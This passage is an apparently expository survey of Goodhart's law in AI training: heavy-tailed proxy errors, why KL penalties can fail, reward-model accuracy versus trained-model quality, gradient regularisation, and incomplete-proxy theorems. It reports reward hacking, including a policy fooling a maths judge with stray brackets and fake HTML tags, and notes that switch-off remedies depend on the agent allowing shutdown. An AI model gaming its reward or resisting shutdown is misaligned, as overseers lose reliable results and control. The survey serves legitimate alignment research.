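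They also simulate a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the system has shown them. The proxy is correct except that it underestimates this drift, and its correlation with U is 0.8. Out of 100,000 candidate algorithms, the best has a true utility of 56,539, while the one that scores highest on the proxy has a true utility of 986.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and define four outcomes of optimising V to the limit:

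| Outcome | Correlation among the top plans | Expected true utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Reaches its maximum |
| Benign | Goes to zero | Still reaches its maximum |
| Weak | Not specified | Stays below its maximum |
| Strong | Not specified | Falls to its minimum |

"Benign" therefore means that V stops distinguishing between the top plans while those plans keep getting better as a group. The 2024 paper counted this as a very weak Goodhart law. "Strong" now has a stricter definition, under which the power-law example above, where U returns to its average, would count as weak. Maier and colleagues use "benign" more loosely, for cases where U has a heavier tail than the error.

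If U and the error are jointly normal, dependence leaves the conclusion unchanged. Let a be the variance of U, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. For a high threshold m,

$$E[U \mid V > m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m,$$

and the correlation among the top plans still goes to zero, so the outcome is benign. The paper assumes that a is larger than b. This guarantees that a + c, the covariance of U and V, is positive, which is all the result needs. For jointly normal variables, then, any positive correlation makes optimisation safe on average. Dependence changes only the rate. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, expected true utility rises by 0.8 for each unit of m if c = 0, by 0.71 if c = 0.25 and by 1 if c = −0.25.

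Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example with a light-tailed U and a heavy-tailed error that depends on U. U is never negative and averages 1, and large errors occur mostly on plans with U near zero. Expected true utility falls to zero, its minimum, whereas with an independent error it would return to 1. A lighter error tail also does more damage in this example, whereas under independence a heavier tail is worse. If the error's density shrinks like $x^{-b}$ and its smallest value is 1, expected true utility above a threshold m is about $m^{-(b-1)}$, so at m = 10 it is about 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.0001 for b = 5. This is one constructed example, and the paper has no results for a heavy-tailed U.

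Its abstract states more generally that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both tails are light. That is true of jointly normal variables but not of light tails in general. Kwa and colleagues describe a counterexample in which U is normal with variance 1, and the error is normal with variance 4 when U lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. V is right on average at every level of U. Yet as V grows, nearly all the top plans come from the noisy middle range, and expected true utility approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper puts the limit at 0, but within the middle range the better plans still have the advantage.)

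Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a general version for a bounded U. If the error is normal and its size depends on U, selecting extremely hard on V leads to plans at whichever level of U has the noisiest scores. When bad plans have the noisiest scores, the agent does worse than if it chose at random. In one of their simulations where this kind of error caused a decline in U, V still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

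### What a KL penalty guarantees

Kwa and colleagues show that the usual KL penalty in language-model training gives no protection if V is heavy-tailed under the base policy. However high the target for V and however small the KL limit, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit.

The proof raises the probability of scores above t to c/t, for some constant c. This adds at least about c to the average of V, because each of those scores exceeds t. The KL cost is at most about

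$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{P(V>t)}.$$

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost goes to zero as t increases. Suppose scores above t have probability $t^{-3}$ under the base policy:

- A policy that scores above 1,000 in 1% of its replies gains about 15 on V, at a KL divergence of 0.15.
- A policy that scores above a million in one reply per 100,000 also gains about 15, at a KL divergence of 0.0003.

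If V were normal with variance 1, scoring above 1,000 in 1% of replies would cost a KL divergence of about 5,000.

These policies behave like the base policy almost all the time. If U is light-tailed, a KL divergence near zero keeps expected true utility near its original value, so V can grow without limit while U does not improve. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, though the theorem establishes only a failure to improve, which is milder than the name suggests.

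If U and the error are independent and light-tailed, and U has no upper limit, expected true utility grows without limit as developers weaken the penalty.

The negative result proves that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. In one experiment, Kwa and colleagues trained a small language model on a reward model's score, which stood in for U, plus an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for using the word "the". They adjusted the penalty to hold KL divergence near a target. The model first wrote reasonable text with a few extra "the"s, but later it wrote little except "the", and the proxy reward passed a billion. They note that limiting the size of rewards would have prevented this.

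In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace KL with Rényi divergences, a family whose order-2 member is log(1 + χ²). They prove that these divergences limit the gain in V for a broad class of heavy tails. They tested this by raising a proxy's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs, which makes the tails heavier without changing the ranking. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed, while with Rényi penalties it mostly rose and levelled off. However, the theorem limits only the gain in V, and U can still fall when that gain is small.

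Raising scores to a power does not change their order, so it has no effect on an agent that draws N plans and takes the highest-scoring one. A heavy tail in V depends partly on the scale used for the scores, and developers can remove it by rescaling them. This fixes the problem with the KL penalty but does not help if the proxy's top-ranked plans are bad.

### Measuring the tails of reward models

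Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each to score 30,000 random strings of tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. Pythia's scores on the random strings and Starling's on the Llama texts looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on the random strings were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

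Random sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, so they also searched for high-scoring strings. The best one they found was so improbable under the chat model that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from that model and raise the average score by only 0.026. They did not search every possible string, but nothing they found resembled the enormous rewards at low KL divergence that catastrophic Goodhart requires. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe open reward models as often roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, but they found heavier tails when they trained a model to find a reward model's flaws.

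All of these measurements are of V, because nobody can observe the error without knowing U. If V is light-tailed, the error usually is too, but the error may still depend on U. Kwa and colleagues suspect that it does, because over-optimisation occurs even with reward models that appear light-tailed.

Gui and colleagues took a more relevant measurement, using tasks with checkable answers, where U is 1 for a correct reply and 0 for a wrong one. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 replies per prompt, and compared the top eighth of replies by score with the average reply. The top eighth was at least as good in 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task. The six exceptions were all on one programming task, where choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs could be much worse than choosing one at random. For a Starling 7B model, doing so reduced the share of correct programs by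 16.5 percentage points.

They also tested which statistics predict where a limit on N would help. The quality of the top-ranked replies and ordinary ranking accuracy both predicted this very well, and the data could not separate the two. The spread of the scores' upper tail can be measured without knowing U, but it was useless as a predictor, which is a serious limitation of tail measurements on V alone.

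### What a finite sample can show

Estimating a tail means extrapolating from the few largest values in a sample. The usual tool, the Hill estimator, divides each of the top K values by the next largest value after them and averages the logarithms of these ratios. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) applies it to proxy scores between 0 and 1 by converting each score s to 1/(1 − s), which it treats as heavy-tailed. The theory fits the most extreme values best, but using only those makes the estimate noisy. Increasing K reduces the noise but brings in ordinary values that follow a different pattern. El-Mhamdi and Hoang list estimating the tail of the error as an open problem, since it also requires samples of U and some way to check independence.

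No amount of care removes the basic difficulty. Suppose the error is normal except on one plan in a million, where it comes from a t distribution. A sample of 10,000 plans would almost certainly look normal, though under extreme selection the t errors would eventually dominate. Gui and colleagues make the limit precise. If two cases differ only in the top fraction δ of plans by score, the expected true utility of the best of N draws differs between them by at most

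$$(\text{range of } U)\,\bigl(1-(1-\delta)^N\bigr).$$

In the running example, the exploit is the top 0.1% and the range of U is 11. Whatever the top 0.1% contains, it can change the result by at most 0.11 for an agent that takes the best of 10 draws, but by up to 7 for one that takes the best of 1,000. A sample of size n can therefore support only selection much weaker than one in n.

The same inequality makes the distinction between light and heavy tails matter less in practice. In the simulations by Gui and colleagues, t errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom caused a decline within 512 draws every time. With 30 degrees of freedom, the error is still heavy-tailed and the decline must come eventually, but it had not begun by 512 draws. A developer who never draws more than 512 candidates could treat that error as normally distributed.

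### Bounded utilities

Real systems have a finite number of possible outputs, so their errors are never strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and follows a heavy-tailed pattern up to its limit.

If U is bounded, both the gain and the harm are limited, so true utility cannot grow without limit as it does in several of the results above. When the error is also independent, Gui and colleagues show that expected true utility approaches its maximum if the error is normal, levels off below the maximum if the error has exponential tails, and returns to the average if the tails are heavier than exponential.

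A bound on V makes the KL penalty somewhat useful again. The gain in V is then subject to the same limit as in the error envelope, $M\sqrt{d/2}$, where M is the range of V's scores and d is the KL divergence, so the gain must vanish as d goes to zero. But M may be large. The gain of 15 at a divergence of 0.0003 requires a range of only about 1,200. A bound also doesn't help when the error depends on U, as in the running example.

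Designers can bound V by clipping it, which is harmless if extreme scores are mostly error. But if U also has a heavy tail, clipping introduces a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and an agent whose reward is capped at a fixed gain or loss has no reason to prefer a bad loss to a ruinous one when both exceed the limit.

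## What test accuracy says about reward models for language models

Developers of language models usually test a reward model by checking how often it agrees with people's choices between two replies, and they rarely measure error tails or angles. This rate of agreement is also a measure of closeness, and probably the most widely used one.

### Fitting and scoring a reward model

The data are comparisons. A person sees a prompt and two replies and picks the better one. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that the choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

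$$P(\text{reply 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

A gap of 0 gives a coin flip, a gap of 1 a 73% chance of picking the better reply, and a gap of 3 a 95% chance. Developers adjust V to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of

$$\log\bigl(1+e^{V(\text{rejected})-V(\text{chosen})}\bigr).$$

*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of held-out pairs that V ranks in the right order. Testers don't have U, so they count the rater's choice as right, though raters' choices are noisy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* simulated 300,000 choices with the formula above, and 33.6% of them went against the true reward that generated them. A perfect reward model would score only 66% on such data.

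Even with noiseless labels, high accuracy does not guarantee that a proxy is safe to optimise. In the running example, 90,099 pairs of plans differ in true utility. V ranks the 89,100 pairs of a good and an ordinary plan correctly and the 999 pairs that include the exploit incorrectly, so its accuracy is 98.9%. Maximising V still selects the worst plan. In the version with a million plans, accuracy rises to 99.999% and the result is no better.

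A proxy can also have low accuracy and still lead to a good choice. If it puts one good plan at the top and ranks all the others backwards, its accuracy is 1% and its regret is zero. This is possible because accuracy counts every pair of plans equally, while a maximiser's choice depends only on which plan ranks first.

### Over-optimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of what happens when a language model optimises a learned reward. Human labels would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the true utility U. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always preferring the reply it scored higher. The researchers trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised each proxy separately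 by reinforcement learning and by choosing the reply it scored highest out of n.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. The gold score, measured from its starting value, followed two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. Roughly, α measures how much the proxy helps at first and β measures how quickly that help wears off. The peak is at $\alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-n and $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning. All the gains are gone by four times the KL divergence at the peak under best-of-n, and by about 7.4 times under reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions then held up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right very close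 to the start, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies had a smaller β. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Above that, more data helped. Quadrupling the data helped a lot, but going over the same data four times made no difference. The size of the model being trained mattered less. Models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, though the larger one gained less from optimisation.

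Gao and colleagues found that proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons had roughly similar gold scores after best-of-1,000, whatever mix of size and data had produced that loss. They call this weak evidence. The test pairs and the optimised replies also came from the same model, which makes the test about as favourable as it can be. Because U was itself a reward model, the experiment leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what people want.

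*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgements in place of U.

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws* proposes one. Suppose the true rewards of replies are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $s_U$. With M comparisons and a KL limit of K, no method can gain more than

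$$s_U\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where p is the share of the compared replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The reason is that M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, and the best of k normal draws lies only about $s_U\sqrt{2\log k}$ above the average. Squaring the number of comparisons therefore raises the limit by only about 41%.

In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons for proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, and a curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%. The exact form is uncertain, although the larger proxies favoured the square root when labels were noiseless. The evidence for slow growth is much stronger, since curves in $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted badly. The formula also assumes independent normal rewards,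 which rule out exploits, so it limits the possible gain but not the possible harm.

### Do benchmark scores predict the trained model?

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a test of 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, a reward model must choose between one acceptable reply and three bad ones. The researchers then checked whether scores on the test predicted anything useful.

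Benchmark scores predicted how well reward models performed in best-of-n sampling. In one study, 113 reward models each picked from 16 replies to questions in maths, coding, general knowledge and other areas. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen replies was 0.87. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, which is what accuracy measures. Taking the best of 16 is also mild optimisation, with a KL divergence of at most 1.84, so the reward model mostly scores ordinary replies.

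Benchmark scores predicted results much less well for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train an 8-billion-parameter model that initially averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Well-matched reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised that average to around 60, so a higher score made almost no difference. Some of the top-scoring reward models hardly improved it at all, and these had either been built on a different base model from the one in training or learned from different prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that good accuracy is necessary for reinforcement learning but not sufficient, and they advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

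Other groups have looked for a score that predicts the trained model's quality better than accuracy does. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. The accuracy of the verdicts alone predicted quality weakly. A score based on checking both the verdicts and the reasons had a 0.947 correlation with quality on one benchmark, though some of the reward models compared came from the paper's own method. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, also reports that its scores correlate more strongly with the trained model's quality than other benchmarks' scores do. These correlations are hard to compare because, as Malik and colleagues point out, they depend on the tasks used to measure quality.

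### Rewards that are accurate but too flat

Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. The gaps make no difference to a maximiser, but they matter for language models, which learn by *policy gradient*. This method makes replies more likely in proportion to how far they score above average. If V ranks every reply correctly but gives nearly the same score to all the replies the model is likely to write, the model has almost nothing to learn from.

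Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the time needed for a fixed gain in true reward is at least proportional to

$$\bigl(\text{variance of } V \text{ over the initial model's replies}\bigr)^{-1/3}.$$

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 thus makes this minimum time ten times longer, however accurate V is.

They tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, with a strong reward model as U. Five proxies learned from different mixtures of the model's own replies and replies from an existing dataset. A sixth was U itself, squashed so that it kept the ranking but lost most of the spread. Here are the two extremes of the mixture, the squashed reward and U:

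| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the model's own replies | Accuracy on the dataset's replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on the model's own replies | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on the dataset's replies | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, squashed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squashed reward raised true reward more slowly than less accurate proxies did. Over the first couple of epochs, training on one proxy raised true reward more than training on U directly. Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own replies and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's replies. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94. The negative correlations are weak evidence that accuracy hurts, because there were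 only six reward models and the researchers built one of them to have high accuracy and low variance.

Variance is more practical than any measure that involves U, because developers can compute it from V alone. But it predicts how fast optimisation proceeds, not whether true reward improves. With longer training, optimising the proxies levelled off sooner than optimising U and sometimes made true reward fall. In another experiment by Razin and colleagues, which used four public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised its own score the most, but that reward model was inaccurate and true reward did not rise correspondingly. The best reward model also depended on which language model was being trained, since the same reward model can give clearly different scores to one model's replies and nearly equal scores to another's.

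### Harmless and helpful errors

Accuracy also treats every misranked pair as equally bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that under policy gradient some errors do nothing and others speed up learning. In the simplest case each reply has its own adjustable score, which sets its probability. The score of reply y then changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(V(y) - \text{average } V\bigr).$$

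Because of the factor π(y), a common reply that is slightly above average can gain faster than a rare reply that is excellent. Suppose three replies have true rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1 and probabilities of 60%, 39% and 1%. The average reward is 0.244, so the mediocre reply, with reward 0.6, gains at a rate of 0.139 and the best one at 0.0076. Training on the true reward therefore moves the model towards the mediocre reply, and it can stay stuck near such replies for an arbitrarily long time. If a proxy wrongly gave the mediocre reply a reward of 0, only the best reply would gain.

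Shang and colleagues also prove that errors on replies the initial model almost never writes have a negligible effect. This sounds like good news about exploits, but the result covers only a limited amount of training, and how rare the reply must be tightens exponentially with training time. The exploit in the running example starts at 0.1%, and at first it gains about twice as fast as any good plan. This advantage compounds. If the agent follows the exact policy gradient, true utility rises from 0.09 to only about 0.11 before the exploit takes over and drags it down to −10. Steepest ascent through the occupancy measures, with the same V and the same starting point, reached 0.78 before it fell. The damage from an error therefore depends on the learning algorithm as well as on the proxy. (Real training uses samples, so a short run might never come across the exploit at all.)

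Shang and colleagues used their theory to build accuracy measures that give harmful errors more weight. Across several families of language model, these measures usually predicted the trained model's quality better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

### Steering towards places where the reward model is right

Developers can try to keep training in regions where their current reward model is accurate, instead of choosing a better one. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) do this in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by avoiding sharp peaks in V. They assume that similar replies have similar true rewards, so if V differs sharply between two similar replies, it must be wrong about at least one of them.

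This gives a bound on the Bradley–Terry loss, which developers minimise when they fit V. Suppose a fraction P of the policy's pairs are similar replies for which V's scores differ by more than 2, though their true rewards differ by at most 0.1. The loss is then at least 0.25P higher than it is for the true reward. A policy that produces fewer such pairs reduces this source of error.

*Gradient regularisation* puts the idea into practice by maximising

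$$J_V(\pi) - \lambda\,\lVert\nabla J_V(\pi)\rVert^2.$$

The gradient ∇ is taken over the language model's parameters. If it is large, a small change to the parameters would change the reward a lot. To estimate the effect of the penalty, the training program takes a small step along the gradient, computes the gradient again and compares the two gradients. In one experiment this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the replies.

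For the chat tests, the table shows how often a judge preferred the model's reply to a reference reply. For the maths tests, it shows true accuracy, and the reward came from a small AI judge that had access to the right answer.

| Training | Chat, 1.5B | Chat, 3B | Maths, 0.5B | Maths, 1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 21.7% | 44.2% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
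| KL penalty | 27.6% | 52.8% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 29.2% | 59.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the policy learned to fool the maths judge with stray brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger model lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. In a separate summarisation test with a gold reward model, the Bradley–Terry loss on the policy's current replies fell whenever the gradient shrank. This is the most direct support for the theory, because it measures V's accuracy on the replies the policy is actually producing.

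The proof covers continuous actions, not text. It isn't obvious what makes two replies similar, since one wrong digit can make a correct solution incorrect. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour a broad region where V is wrong. If raters consistently overrate long answers, for example, V may be high and smooth over all of them. The chat tests would not have caught this, since the same AI model supplied the training preferences and judged the results.

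### Following the correlation during training

*Better Call Reward*, the legal-reasoning study, tracks how closely the proxy matches the true reward during training by computing their correlation over a moving window of recent replies. A value near 1 means that the two still agree. The correlation hovered around zero, was often negative, and ended at −0.020. This is unsurprising, because the proxy rewarded citations, jargon and length and ignored correctness, but a developer watching the correlation would have had good reason to stop training early.

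Accuracy on 320 yes-or-no questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mostly because the model stopped answering. The share of replies with an answer in the required form fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. Replies had grown until they filled the limit of 256 tokens, and the answer was supposed to come last. *Better Call Reward* tested only one model with one random seed, and its results don't show whether the model had learned to avoid committing to an answer or had reached the token limit before giving one.

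The true reward barely reflected this. It was 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, so the average moved only from about 0.10 to 0.035. A running correlation is only as informative as the version of U used to compute it. The study's other monitor, a score for how lawyerly a reply looked, failed because it depended mainly on length. The proxy rewarded length, so training pushed the score close to its maximum.

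In the running example, a window of recent plans has the same weakness as any small random sample. At first it usually misses the exploit, and the correlation between proxy and true utility is then exactly 1. On the steepest path, the correlation falls as the exploit becomes more common and reaches −1 once the ordinary plans are gone. By then the agent takes the exploit about one time in 50, which is early enough to catch the problem in a chatbot still in training but too late for an agent whose mistakes are irreversible. A low correlation doesn't always mean trouble, because with jointly normal errors the correlation goes to zero among the top plans while true utility keeps rising.

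### When the raters want different things

A single reward model assumes that all raters share one U. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, drop this assumption and measure closeness as a ratio. Each user has their own utilities between 0 and 1, and U is the average over users. The *distortion* of a training method is

$$\frac{\text{highest average utility of any policy within the KL limit}}{\text{average utility of the policy that the method produces}},$$

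taken for the worst possible population and with unlimited data. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that users might get only a third of what they could have had.

The probability that a user chooses one reply over another follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference between the replies' utilities multiplied by a constant b. If a user picks a worthless reply over a perfect one 1% of the time, b is about 4.6.

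Some loss is unavoidable, because comparisons don't fully reveal how strongly people feel. Suppose 19% of users value reply A at 1 and all other replies at 0, while the remaining 81% value A at 0 and every other reply at 0.1. The few strong preferences and the many weak ones cancel out, so A wins half its comparisons. The other replies also tie with each other. The data look like coin flips, yet A is worth 0.19 on average and every other reply only 0.08. If each user gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

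$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}},$$

which is about 2.34 at b = 4.6.

*Nash learning* achieves this figure under any KL limit. It looks for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against every other policy within the limit. The usual method, which fits one reward model and maximises it, does worse. Its distortion is at most 5.5 at b = 4.6 without a KL limit, but with a limit the worst case grows exponentially with b.

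An example with three replies shows how a KL limit hurts:

| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value to 96% of users | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Value to 4% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Wins against C | 4.4% | 4.9% | – |

If C appears in the comparisons 100 times as often as A or B, the rewards for A and B depend almost entirely on how they do against C. The reward model therefore scores B slightly above A, although A beats B 69% of the time. If the base policy writes A and B equally often and C almost never, a KL limit of log 2 (about 0.69) keeps C out of reach but allows the policy to move entirely to B. Optimisation then produces a policy that writes only B, so users get a utility of 0.04 when they could have had 0.19, a distortion of 4.8. Pairwise accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, because the reward model predicts about 95% of held-out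 comparisons correctly.

All these bounds for the usual method assume that the two replies in a pair are drawn independently. If certain replies tend to appear together, the method's distortion is unbounded for every positive b, but the guarantee for Nash learning still holds. Gölz and colleagues see this as a risk for Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models that uses the same Bradley–Terry fit, because the site shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

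Unlike regret, a ratio needs a meaningful zero. If the utilities in the running example are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the exploit is worth 0, an ordinary plan 0.91 and a good plan 1. An agent that always takes an ordinary plan then has a ratio of 1.1, and one that always takes the exploit has an infinite ratio. If the exploit were removed and the utilities rescaled again, ordinary plans would be worth 0, and the harmless agent that always takes them would have an infinite ratio.

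## Proxies that omit or confuse part of what matters

Proxies often leave something out because nobody can measure it. A company that recommends videos can easily count clicks, but it has no comparable measure of its users' well-being. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give conditions under which optimising any fixed proxy that leaves out part of what matters eventually makes true utility arbitrarily low.

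### Attributes that share a budget

In their model, L numbers describe the world, one for each attribute that people care about. U depends on all of them and V on only some, and both functions rise continuously with every attribute they include. Each attribute has a lowest possible level, and raising any attribute uses up some of a limited, shared supply of resources. The agent may take any route through the states these resources allow, as long as V eventually approaches its highest attainable value (or grows without limit if there is none).

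Suppose a recommendation system affects two attributes, ad revenue x and user well-being y. The zero points are arbitrary, so levels can be negative. The budget requires x + y ≤ 4, and true utility is

$$U = (1-2^{-x}) + (1-2^{-y}).$$

Each unit gained is worth half as much as the one before it, and each unit lost costs twice as much as the one before it. V counts only revenue. Here is one route the system might take:

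| Stage | Revenue x (also V) | Well-being y | True utility U |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 3 | 0.88 |
| Spare budget used up | 1 | 3 | 1.38 |
| Best point | 2 | 2 | 1.50 |
| Past the best point | 4 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Far past it | 7 | −3 | −6.01 |

Trading well-being for revenue is worthwhile at first, because revenue is scarce. Past the midpoint, each trade gives up valuable well-being for revenue the company already has plenty of, but the proxy V continues to rise.

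If the agent settles on an outcome, every attribute that the proxy V omits is at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the agent could reduce it slightly, spend the freed budget on revenue and score higher on V.

That alone doesn't make the result bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's stronger claim requires a condition on U and the budget together. Ignoring the attributes' lower limits, the states within the budget that have a true utility of at least u must form a *compact* set for every number u. A compact set includes its boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction, so changing the world far enough always puts it over budget or makes it worse than u. In the example, true utility can stay above −100 only if neither attribute falls below about −6.7, and the budget then keeps both below about 10.7.

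If this condition holds, then for any u and any incomplete proxy, true utility ends up at or below u as long as some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The proof compares two maxima. For u = 0, the highest revenue among feasible states with a U of at least 0 is about 4.98, and compactness guarantees that this maximum exists. From that state, the agent can gain more revenue by lowering well-being a little further, so the highest attainable V is above 4.98. Once V stays above 4.98, U stays below 0, regardless of the agent's route.

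Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse. If the set isn't compact for some u, there is an incomplete proxy that an agent can optimise fully while true utility keeps returning to u or above.

Diminishing returns are the main way to satisfy the condition. An attribute's *sensitivity* is the true utility that one more unit adds, divided by the amount of the budget that unit uses. The condition holds if U and the budget are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, each unit of any attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of the budget, and each attribute's sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as its level increases.

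The paper's illustration fits the theorem less well. A content recommender has four attributes, U is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Optimising any two of the attributes eventually lowers U below its starting value, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain with the theorem. But this constraint keeps U at or above −20, so the loss is limited. The constraint also breaks the model's rule that raising an attribute always uses up budget, because raising a negative attribute towards zero reduces its square.

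That rule is a strong assumption. If a factory's output depends on the health of its workers, an agent that maximises output has a reason to protect their health even when V omits it. The model excludes such links and assumes that all attributes compete for the same resources.

### Limiting impact and updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse several remedies, assuming that returns do not increase (U is concave) and costs per unit do not fall.

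One option is to forbid the agent to change any attribute that V omits. If V equals U with those attributes fixed at their present levels, every gain in V is an equal gain in U. In the example, the agent would hold well-being at 3, raise revenue to 1 and stop at a true utility of 1.38. This is higher than the starting utility but below the maximum, which requires giving up some well-being.

Another remedy lets people replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the agent off. Without further restrictions, this achieves nothing, because the agent might destroy an enormous amount of well-being between two updates to gain a little revenue. The policy with the best guaranteed outcome is therefore to switch it off immediately.

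The guarantee improves if the agent is *efficient*, meaning that it never changes an attribute more than its gain in V requires. It can still reduce well-being, but only as much as it must to increase revenue. If the designers then put the most sensitive attributes into V, any increase in V also increases U within some region around the current state. If the agent moves slowly enough to stay within that region until the next update, true utility rises at every step.

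Revenue is eight times as sensitive as well-being at the start of the example, so V should include revenue. The two sensitivities become equal at the best point, where the guarantee no longer holds and the designers switch the system off. With more attributes, the method can stop too early. Suppose there are three attributes at levels 2, 2 and 5, with the same value formula as before, and V can include only one. The first two tie for most sensitive, so there is no guarantee, even though moving resources from the third to either of them would help.

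Combining both remedies avoids this. At each update, V includes the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds all others fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeating this leads to the best state the budget allows. If three attributes start at levels 4, 2 and 0 with a budget of 6, one trade between the first and the third brings all three to 2, and true utility rises from 1.69 to its maximum of 2.25.

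The guarantee requires a lot of information. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper on when maximising a proxy does harm, Neth points out that different attributes enter V at different times, so designers must be able to measure every one of them. They must also know how much each contributes to U. Designers who could do all this would have little need for a proxy. Holding the remaining attributes fixed is also difficult if nobody can measure them.

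Neth's more modest suggestion is to optimise the best available proxy until things get worse, then stop and look for a better one. People need only a sense of whether true utility is rising or falling. The rule does not guarantee improvement, since U might fall from the first step. People may also notice harm late, or blame the agent for changes with other causes. The rule also works only if the agent lets them switch it off.

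### Does the harm have to be unlimited?

Neth's main target is compactness, which turns out to be too weak in one way and too strong in another.

It is too weak because it doesn't imply that optimisation leaves anyone worse off. If well-being in the example can't fall below 0, the system ends with revenue at 4 and a true utility of 0.94, slightly better than the 0.88 it started with. The theorem only implies that U would fall as low as you like if the lower limit were low enough. One reviewer, in the reviews NeurIPS published with *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), similarly summarised the theorem as saying that an optimal agent performs arbitrarily poorly if an arbitrarily poor region exists.

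Compactness is too strong a condition because it rules out any U that has a lower bound. For example, if no state is worse than −10, then every feasible state has a U of at least −10. The set of these states is never compact, because attributes can be lowered forever without exceeding the budget. Yet U can be squeezed into a fixed range without changing how it ranks states, so the best state stays the same and a maximiser of V still misses it.

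Neth proposes two conditions to replace compactness:

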